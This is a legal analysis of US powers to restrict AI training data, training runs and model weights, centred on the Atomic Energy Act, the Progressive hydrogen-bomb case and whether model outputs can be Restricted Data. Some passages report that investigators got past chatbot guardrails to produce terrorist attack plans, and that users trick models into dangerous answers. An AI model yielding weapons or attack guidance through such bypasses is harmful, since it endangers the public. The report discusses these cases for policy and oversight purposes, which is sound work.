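# US legal powers to restrict AI training data, training runs and models on national-security grounds

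## Where government could step in, and what legal power each step needs

No general US statute requires a company to get government permission before it trains or releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A federal agency that wants to restrict a model on national-security grounds has to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes: keeping nuclear information secret, controlling exports, securing wartime production, responding to economic emergencies and buying goods for the government. These laws differ in what triggers them, who may use them and how officials enforce them.

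The usual worry is that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or attack the computers that run critical infrastructure. The worry can also be about training data, the text, code, images or measurements from which a model learns. Officials warned of such a danger may be confident it is real and still have no power to act. Their power depends largely on how far the developer has got by the time they receive the warning.

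### One model, from data to published weights

Suppose an American company is building a general-purpose model that officials suspect will be able to help design a pathogen. The company starts by collecting training data. At this stage, the government could withhold data it holds, forbid the company to use a particular dataset, or order the company to delete one. Acting this early burdens everyone comparatively little because no model exists yet. But an order to one company doesn't affect copies that others hold, and deleting a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

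The government could next step in at the training run, the weeks or months of computation on many chips that produce the model. It could order the developer to halt the run, order a cloud company to stop renting out the chips, or keep the chips from reaching the developer. Developers save copies of the unfinished model as they go, so a halted run can usually resume. A halt also does not undo the training already done, because someone with a copy could finish the job elsewhere.

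The training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company may at first use the model only internally, while staff test it and use it for software and research. The government could limit which employees have access, demand tests or tighter security, or order the company to destroy the weights. Destroying the weights works only if no copy has left the company, and it does not affect what the model has already produced, such as a working design or text that another model has since been trained on.

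Most companies then sell access to a hosted model, which stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and answers users remotely. The developer can cut off one customer, one country or everybody, and can restore access just as easily, but users keep the answers they have already received. The government has intervened at this stage once, in June 2026, when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's Claude models. Officials then negotiated the return of the model they had pulled offline, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

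The company might instead publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". An order is of real use only before publication. Afterwards, the government can have the file removed from a website, but people who downloaded it keep their copies, and the developer can't switch them off. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, a law-review survey by a Marine Corps lawyer, points out that using open-source code requires no transaction, so laws that regulate transactions, such as restrictions on investment and exports, may not apply. Massey thinks the United States has had some success in regulating the hardware and data that AI needs, but much more trouble with software and algorithms.

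Officials learn most about a model's abilities by testing it after training, when the weights already exist. Before and during training, when they could still prevent the model from being created, they have little more than forecasts to show a judge.

### The kinds of legal power

The mildest legal power is to require companies to report what they are doing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the Congressional Research Service summarised as models trained on broad data that someone could easily modify to perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report on their training runs, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour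 out of a model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A reporting requirement does not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, but without one an agency may not know that a training run has begun.

A licence requirement goes further, since it forbids an activity until an agency gives permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses, keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all foreign destinations. Advanced AI chips are on the list. A newer rule, examined in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, also requires certain chips to pass a security review in the United States. The company bears the delay because it can't ship the goods while the agency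 considers its application.

Agencies usually make such rules by publishing a proposal and taking comments, which is slow. BIS can move faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for specified transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, but binds only the company that receives it. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent one to the chip maker Nvidia covering exports of certain chips to China and Russia, because it saw a risk of military use.

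An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys is in contempt of court. The government has to persuade a judge that the company has broken a statute or is about to. For example, under the Atomic Energy Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid acts that the Energy Department believes will violate the Act. Agencies also get court-backed remedies through settlements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has reached several settlements that required companies to delete models built from illegally collected data.

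Criminal penalties work mainly by deterrence, because prosecution normally follows the harm or the attempt. They also tend to depend on what the defendant knew. The federal biological weapons statute, for example, punishes a person who *knowingly* develops such a weapon or helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. That wording is a poor fit for a company that releases a general-purpose model while aware that some unknown customer might misuse it.

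Finally, the government can refuse to buy. It can write safety conditions into its contracts, or designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude that supplier's products from procurement on security grounds. Courts have generally let presidents attach conditions to contracts if the conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, which is a lenient test. A company that can live without federal business may ignore the conditions and keep training and publishing models. The pressure grows if the government also forbids its contractors to deal with that company.

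### Why officials need a statute

A grave danger does not by itself give a president the power to order a company to stop. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar claim of power during the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman, expecting a nationwide steel strike to endanger national defence, ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Court held the seizure unlawful by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither.

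Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them. It called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress has since let that part of the Act lapse, so a president could not use it to seize a data centre today.

Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which lawyers now often use, as a three-category test. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain (in a "zone of twilight") when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. A presidential order to halt a training run would fall in the zone of twilight at best if no statute authorised it. An agency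 has even less freedom to act, because it has only the powers Congress gives it and, under the major questions doctrine, needs clear authorisation to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

### No licensing law, and a list of substitutes

Congress has not supplied that authorisation for AI models in general. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* in June 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal law regulating AI. Without one, he expected the government to continue with "ad hoc legal contortions" using export controls and supply-chain designations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and states that nothing in the scheme authorises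 mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argued in August 2026 that the administration was still running a de facto licensing system.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but none had reached the House floor as of September 17. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would come close to a true blocking power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays from Reuters that it would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from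 erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive, with the president still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

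Lawyers had looked for substitutes well before this. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, is probably the first systematic survey. (The law firm Steptoe published a broader guide, *AI and National Security Law*, in the same month, July 2024.) Bullock and colleagues asked whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips, the creation of advanced models and their release. Their short answer was "no", which they followed with a review of eleven groups of laws in descending order of relevance, deliberately including far-fetched candidates. They estimated how likely the government was to use each law, but not how likely it was to win in court, because that would depend too much on the details.

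The Defense Production Act came first in their ranking; the Biden administration was then using it to collect the reports described above. Export controls, already in use and judged likely to be used further, came second with the most confident forecast. Emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers followed. Review of foreign investment in American companies was sixth. The Atomic Energy Act was seventh, judged "somewhat unlikely" to support licensing without new legislation. Copyright and antitrust law came next. The statutes on biological and chemical weapons and the programme that regulates who may hold dangerous pathogens came last.

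The list has held up unevenly as a forecast. It ranked the Defense Production Act first partly because of a use that ended when President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order. Its forecast about export controls was accurate. Bullock and colleagues even asked whether BIS could tell a developer that its model would help terrorists make biological weapons and forbid the developer to release it. They left the question open, mainly because the First Amendment protects speech. The list omits supply-chain risk designations, one of the two tools Froman singled out in 2026.

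The table shows which stages of a model's life cycle each of the main statutes might cover. Restricted Data, in the first row, is the Atomic Energy Act's category of secret information on nuclear weapons, special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy.

| Statute | What it regulates | Points it might reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted Data | Training data; training run; hosted release; publication of weights |
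| Export Control Reform Act | Exports of goods, software and technology, including their release to foreign persons inside the United States | Training run, through chips; internal use by foreign staff; hosted release; publication of weights |
| Defense Production Act | Industrial production for national defence, and information about it | Training run; internal use; hosted release; publication of weights |
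| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency | Training runs that foreign customers rent; hosted release abroad; transfer of weights abroad |
| Procurement and supply-chain laws | What the government buys, and from whom | Every point, for companies that want government business |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Training data; hosted release; publication of weights |
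| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Certain electronic devices in war or national emergency | Training run; hosted release |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Making such weapons, or knowingly helping others to | Training run; hosted release; publication of weights |

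## How the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret

Most of the statutes in that table regulate goods, transactions or purchases. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also regulates information, including information that a private person works out without government help. The classification specialist Arvin Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the Act and its 1946 predecessor are the only US statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials keep a patent application secret, comes close. The Atomic Energy Act licenses reactors and nuclear materials under a separate system.

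### What counts as Restricted Data

Section 11(y) of the Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects. The Energy Department repeats the definition in its own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018):

1. atomic weapons (their design, manufacture or use);
2. the production of special nuclear material;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

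The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. It has no exception for data that come from a private laboratory or are already in a library. The Act also defines "design" broadly, and in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the word covers plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research and development data behind them.

Most other government secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which requires an official with the necessary authority to decide that the information needs protection. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

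Information that fits the Act's definition of Restricted Data is in that category from the moment someone creates it, without any official deciding to classify it. This is the "born secret" doctrine, which Quist calls "born classified". On this reading, officials can remove information from the category but can't add to it. A physicist working at home could produce Restricted Data without anyone in government knowing it exists. The Act doesn't forbid her to create it, but it does forbid her to pass it to anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist notes that she could even be barred from possessing her own work, because she has no security clearance.

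### The 1946 and 1954 Acts

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government took an interest. From February 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and in 1940 a committee of scientists began to review such papers before publication. One paper they withheld reported that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

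After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress had difficulty separating the two. Members also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and reports in early 1946 of Soviet spying reinforced their doubts. The law they passed that August covered nearly all information about atomic energy.

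In 1954, Congress replaced the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, largely so that private companies could build power reactors. The new Act kept the category of Restricted Data almost unchanged and explicitly added weapon design, but made release easier. Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" defence and security. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create an "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgement.

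Congress may not have meant to make nuclear information secret at birth. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of American nuclear secrecy, doubts that the drafters intended this. The wording partly counts against his view, since the 1946 definition covered "all data" on the listed subjects except what officials chose to release. But the drafters may have been thinking mainly of the wartime bomb project's own files, and hardly at all of a private citizen working from published books.

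### How information leaves the category

Section 142 of the Act, in the volume of the U.S. Code on *The Public Health and Welfare*, provides two main ways for information to stop being Restricted Data. The first is declassification. The Act assigns this to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose powers over secrecy now belong to the Energy Department. The Department must continuously review Restricted Data and declassify whatever can be published without undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any disagreement.

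The Energy and Defense Departments can also jointly move data on the military use of nuclear weapons out of the Restricted Data category and into one called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified, but military personnel can see it with their ordinary clearances. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence use a similar procedure for information about other countries' nuclear programmes. Since 2013 officials have been able to move both kinds of information back into the Restricted Data category.

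Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, though a sufficiently credible one prompts the Department of Energy to consider declassifying it. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on what they see in the open literature, because a comment could reveal to an adversary which of many published claims is right.

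The Department decides what to protect by starting from presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. Officials presume that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data and that basic science, including mathematics, physics and biology, is unclassified. They then consider, among other things, whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help another country or terrorists get a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, they cannot classify the information.

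These rules look much more like ordinary classification than the born-secret doctrine does. Quist objected to an earlier version for this reason. He argued that if the Act itself makes the information secret, officials can only decide whether it fits the definition and whether to release it. He doubted that the Act lets them use a "significant doubt" test.

### Information from private sources

The Department of Energy's rules allow it to classify privately generated information, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing, and neither may delegate the decision. The Department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, which need not reveal any details. The Secretary first used this procedure on June 26, 2001, for information about a laser process for separating isotopes.

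No court has settled what status such information has before the Secretary acts. The Act's terms make it Restricted Data already, and the rules likewise presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until officials decide. But a company that published before any written decision could reasonably complain that the government had a procedure for warning it and hadn't used it.

In practice, the government has mostly relied on requests, which people have usually followed. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges after the Commission asked them to.

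The best-known private bomb paper is a 1976 term paper by John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, which outlined a crude atomic bomb from public sources. The physicist Freeman Dyson was his adviser. It remains unproven that the government classified the paper, though popular accounts often say it did. Quist does not mention Phillips among the controversies over private Restricted Data, although he includes several that ended with a quiet request. Officials would not have needed to classify the paper, because under the born-secret doctrine anything in it that met the definition of Restricted Data had that status as soon as Phillips wrote it down. Some accounts say agents took a copy away, but even if they did, that would not show that anyone had decided to classify it.

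### The unclassified tier

Between 1955 and 1978 the government declassified much nuclear information, partly to promote commercial power. Some of it helped other countries towards a weapon more than officials had expected, and India's nuclear test in 1974 increased their concern. Officials understood the Act to mean that they could not make declassified data secret again. Quist thinks this is probably why Congress added section 148 in 1981.

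Section 148 lets the Energy Department forbid the unauthorised spread of some unclassified information, known as "unclassified controlled nuclear information". This can include information about facility designs and security measures, and information about weapons if it was once Restricted Data. Since 1983 the power has covered only defence programmes. Officials can use it only if they reasonably expect that release would significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapon production, or of theft, diversion or sabotage.

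This tier covers much less private work than Restricted Data does. According to Quist, the Department's rules apply it only to government information and exempt documents that are already widely available. *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) later clarified which types of information the tier covers. A separate provision, section 147, protects the security plans of private nuclear licensees. The Act gives officials no general power to restrict the spread of information. Under section 146, as recorded in the U.S. Code, they can do so only where this or another law grants them the power.

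### Offences and injunctions

The criminal offences depend heavily on what the defendant intended or had reason to expect. The table lists the main ones, from the U.S. Code.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment, a $100,000 fine, or both |
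| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life imprisonment, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying material that contains Restricted Data and serves certain nuclear work | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life imprisonment, a $20,000 fine, or both |

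The first three offences include attempts and conspiracies. Prosecutors generally have ten years to bring a charge under any of these sections. A lesser offence, section 2277, applies mainly to current and former government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly disclose Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it. The U.S. Code sets its maximum penalty at a fine of $12,500.

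A journalist or scientist who publishes for good motives lacks a spy's "intent to injure" but can still have "reason to believe" that a foreign government will benefit. Once the Energy Department has told an author that her article would help other countries build weapons, she will find it harder to argue that she had no reason to believe it.

Acquiring Restricted Data violates section 2275 only if the person intends to harm the United States or help another country. Having reason to believe the data will be used that way is not enough, so someone who collects it purely out of curiosity doesn't violate the section. Section 2274 covers communicating the data, so someone who works it out alone and tells nobody doesn't violate it.

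Prosecution comes too late to keep a secret, so section 2280 lets the government seek an injunction first. If the Department judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to, the Attorney General can apply to a court. The Department must then prove the actual or impending violation to the judge, who may grant a temporary or permanent injunction but does not have to. The government has used this power to stop a publication in one dispute, in 1979.

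### *United States v. The Progressive*

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, to write about the hydrogen bomb. He pieced together an account of how it works from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy protected very little and kept the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

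On February 27, 1979, the magazine's managing editor sent a copy of the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) describes what followed. The Department's general counsel telephoned the editors on March 1 to ask them not to publish. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9.

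The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the same information and that other nations already had it. The government conceded that some of it was public, but said the article also contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued more broadly that even information from public sources could become secret if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it in a way that created a new danger. Bethe, whose own article was cut by officials in 1950, supported the government, swearing that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's manuscript.

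Warren accepted most of this. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything in print. He also thought that a skilled author could add something to public facts. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

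Warren wrote that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had missed a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and that nobody else had noticed for about a year. He did not believe that the information was as easy to obtain as the defendants claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

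He then found that printing something in a magazine counted as communicating it under the statute, and that the defendants had "reason to believe" publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The editor, Erwin Knoll, had sworn he was totally convinced it would benefit the country, but this did not help him because section 2274(b) does not require bad intent.

An injunction raised a constitutional problem because it would be a prior restraint. Warren relied on a narrow exception that the Supreme Court had described in 1931 for matters such as wartime troop movements. Eight years before Warren's ruling, the Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had not convincingly explained the harm, and no specific statute had applied.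 But he said he would have granted the injunction even without a statute.

Warren's central argument rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren compared the size of these two harms without considering how likely each one was. He had found that the article might speed up another country's weapons programme, but he never estimated how likely that was to lead to a nuclear war. If a judge need only compare the worst outcomes, the government will win any case in which it can describe a catastrophe.

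Warren was uneasy about the result. He had read conflicting affidavits from eminent scientists, and had declined to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions. On March 26 he gave the parties until that afternoon to accept mediation. They did not reach an agreement, so he issued the preliminary injunction. It barred the defendants from disclosing anything in the article "designated by the Secretary of Energy as Restricted Data", according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*. The government's own classification decision therefore determined which passages the magazine could not print.

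Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrote to Senator John Glenn to point out published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied in a classified opinion that the defendants could not get permission to read. In June, Knoll told MPR (1979), a public radio network, that the order prevented him from saying whether a *Milwaukee Sentinel* article on the subject was accurate. He also said the Justice Department's lawyers were letting reporters know they wanted to be rid of the case.

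The government's case against *The Progressive* collapsed after Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, set out the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The government obtained a restraining order against the student newspaper at Berkeley, but the *Madison Press Connection* published the whole letter on a Sunday in September. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*, but said it would look into prosecutions for violating the court orders. The restraint on the magazine had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H Bomb Case*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case as moot on October 1, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

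The case leaves little binding law because Warren's ruling was a trial judge's preliminary decision, which other courts need not follow, and the injunction no longer stood when the case ended. No appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to treat a private citizen's work as secret from birth, or whether a collection of public facts can become Restricted Data. The government can still cite Warren's reasoning, since no higher court rejected it and the statute he applied remains in force. A publisher can reply that the case collapsed before the government had to defend the ruling on appeal. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to cooperate.

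## Whether AI training data, weights or outputs can be Restricted Data

No court appears to have applied the Atomic Energy Act to an AI model. Congress wrote the Act with people and documents in mind, but its definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on the listed subjects, in any form. On its face, that could include training data, model weights or outputs.

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, makes the fullest argument that the Act covers AI. Zhang is a graduate student at Princeton, where Henderson teaches computer science and public affairs. They think the government could already take strong action against a model that outputs nuclear secrets, and that the Act may already forbid releasing some capable models. They write mainly about weights and outputs. Training data raises fewer new problems because it is mostly ordinary documents.

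### Training data

Restricted Data remains Restricted Data when someone copies it into a training set. A leak doesn't declassify a weapons report, so if a developer's web crawl picks up a leaked one, the training set contains Restricted Data even if no one at the company has noticed. A model can still learn most nuclear science from unclassified documents.

One leaked report doesn't make the rest of the training set secret. Officials would probably treat the set like a long document with a secret appendix. If the developer could identify the report, it could solve the problem by deleting it.

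The law is less clear when every document in a dataset is public but the collection reveals something new. The government argued in the *Progressive* case that an author could create Restricted Data by drawing public facts together. A general web crawl fits that theory badly because it leaves the few relevant papers scattered among billions of other pages. The theory would fit better if a company gathered the open literature on weapon design, sorted it by topic and paid physicists to fill the gaps with worked solutions, which is much closer to what Howard Morland did for his *Progressive* article.

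Holding either kind of training set is probably not a crime, because the offence of acquiring Restricted Data requires bad intent. Sharing it is riskier, and developers routinely pass data to cloud companies and to contractors who label it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had reason to believe someone would use the data to harm the United States or help another country. They would find this easier if the developer had published the dataset for anyone to download.

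### Weights

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model might be "born secret" if its weights contain nuclear information that the public could retrieve, though perhaps only the weights attributable to that information would be secret. If the developer can prevent the model from communicating the information, they suggest, perhaps only the outputs are secret. They therefore distinguish hosted models, whose developers can screen each answer, from open-weight models, which are extremely difficult to filter because whoever downloads one controls the software around it.

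This distinction doesn't fit the Act very well. The Act defines Restricted Data by what the data concern, not by how easily people can get them. A drawing of a warhead is Restricted Data even in a locked safe. If a hosted model's weights contain the same design, they would be Restricted Data too, because a filter on the company's server does not remove the design from the weights. The filter does affect whether the company communicates the design to anyone, which is a separate issue.

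Filters also fail. Zhang and Henderson themselves call the safeguards that developers add to finished models "fairly porous". In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). This doesn't show that any of the four would reveal how to design a nuclear weapon. But if a model's legal status depended on its filter, that status could change whenever somebody found a way around the filter.

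It is also unclear when weights "contain" a design. Models memorise some passages of their training data, and users can sometimes get them to repeat those passages word for word. If a model has memorised a secret report, its weights work rather like a compressed copy, and it seems natural to call them Restricted Data. But a model might have learned only public physics and work out a secret when someone asks, as a good physicist might. The design then doesn't exist anywhere until the model produces it, and under the born-secret doctrine it would become Restricted Data only at that point. If the ability to work out a secret were enough to make something Restricted Data, the doctrine would cover physicists too. Zhang and Henderson recognise this difficulty for AI systems that do research on their own, and leave open when the results become "born classified".

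The wording of the main criminal provision, section 2274, helps the government somewhat. It applies to a person who has a document, "model", "instrument" or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress was presumably thinking of physical models in 1954, but "incorporating" fairly describes weights that have memorised a secret. It fits less well if the weights could only help someone derive the secret.

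If weights can be Restricted Data, removing the restricted part would be much harder than it is with an article. Judge Warren's injunction left *The Progressive* free to print everything except the secret passages. A developer has no reliable way to find and remove only the weights that encode one piece of knowledge. It would have to retrain the model without the restricted material, or alter the weights and have someone test them again.

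The case is clearer when a weapons laboratory trains a model on its own secrets. Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025 and then used it to run OpenAI's reasoning models, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. If the laboratory trained one of those models further on weapon designs, officials would surely treat the new weights as classified.

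### Outputs, and who communicates them

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data". They see a high chance of liability even if the model assembled the answer from public sources.

A machine can probably create Restricted Data from public facts, because nothing in the definition requires a human author. A model can also give anyone who asks the skill that Warren thought an author could add to public facts. But a model that only repeats an encyclopedia has added nothing. Someone with a security clearance has to compare the model's answer with the open literature to determine whether it adds anything.

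The paper's estimate of the chance of liability seems too high. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction and never decided whether anyone had committed a crime. Software can't be prosecuted, so prosecutors would have to show that a person or company communicated the information.

When a hosted model outputs Restricted Data, the developer is the obvious party to treat as having disclosed it. The user asks for the information, perhaps with an elaborate trick, but the company's server composes the answer and sends it. The company could reply that none of its employees read the answer, whereas a magazine's editors read an article before they print it. That is a good defence to a criminal charge, which depends on what the company had reason to believe. It is a weaker defence against an injunction, because the injunction would cover future answers and the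 government would already have shown the company a transcript of an earlier one.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and the user's own computer produces the answer. If the user tells nobody the answer, nobody has communicated it, and the user is like the physicist who works out a secret at home. To stop an open-weight release, the government therefore has to persuade a judge that the weights themselves incorporate Restricted Data, while against a hosted model it can rely on the outputs. This difference seems a better basis for Zhang and Henderson's distinction than the presence of a filter.

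### What a developer has reason to believe

Prosecutors who can't prove bad intent would have to rely on the "reason to believe" test. Zhang and Henderson think Warren set a low bar for it. In their reading, once the government had shown that the article could do harm, he assumed the publishers had reason to believe it would. They think another court might treat a developer the same way, especially if the developer had itself warned of the danger. They quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer" to the cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it had predicted a year earlier.

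Such a warning is weak evidence by itself. It concerns models in general and several types of weapon, while liability under the statute depends on what the defendant had reason to believe about particular data. The Energy Department gave the editors of *The Progressive* much more specific notice when it told them before publication that passages in their article were restricted. If courts treated general warnings as proof of guilt, developers would have good reason to stop testing for nuclear risks, or at least to stop publishing what they found.

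A specific test result would be far stronger evidence. If a developer saw its model give a tester what looks like a workable weapon design and published the weights anyway, it could hardly say it had no reason to expect harm, particularly if an official had told it the answer was accurate.

### Secrets that the developer can't check

Most developers will never have such clear evidence, because recognising a nuclear secret requires access to other nuclear secrets. OpenAI tested its o1 model without that access. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons questioned a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, using unclassified but potentially sensitive information. Such a test can show that a model contains a lot of information about nuclear weapons, but not whether any of it is Restricted Data.

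The developer could ask the government whether a model's answers are restricted, but an honest reply may reveal the secret. If an official confirms that an answer is restricted, the developer learns that the model probably got it right. It learns much the same if the official clears nine answers and won't discuss the tenth. The Department's no-comment rule on published claims exists for the same reason. Officials could instead object to the whole model without saying which answer worried them, but the developer would then have to accept the objection without explanation or send an employee with a clearance to hear the reasons.

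The government has faced a similar problem with private laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an official as saying "there's a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work needed a classification review. In the early 1970s this apparently included laser fusion technology at KMS Fusion. A 1972 public notice told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify the Atomic Energy Commission after demonstrating a process that worked. An inventor can comply with such a notice because he knows when his process has worked, but an AI developer may not find out that its model can describe a weapon until someone asks the right question.

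Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these issues, and to tell developers how to test for them. They say private conversations with officials might be enough for a few large laboratories, but smaller developers will need a formal process as their models improve. The Energy Department does not appear to have published such guidance.

### The government's tests of Claude

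One way around the problem is to have officials with clearances do the testing. In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public doesn't know whether either model produced anything restricted.

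After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic says they did this without exchanging secrets or users' data. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

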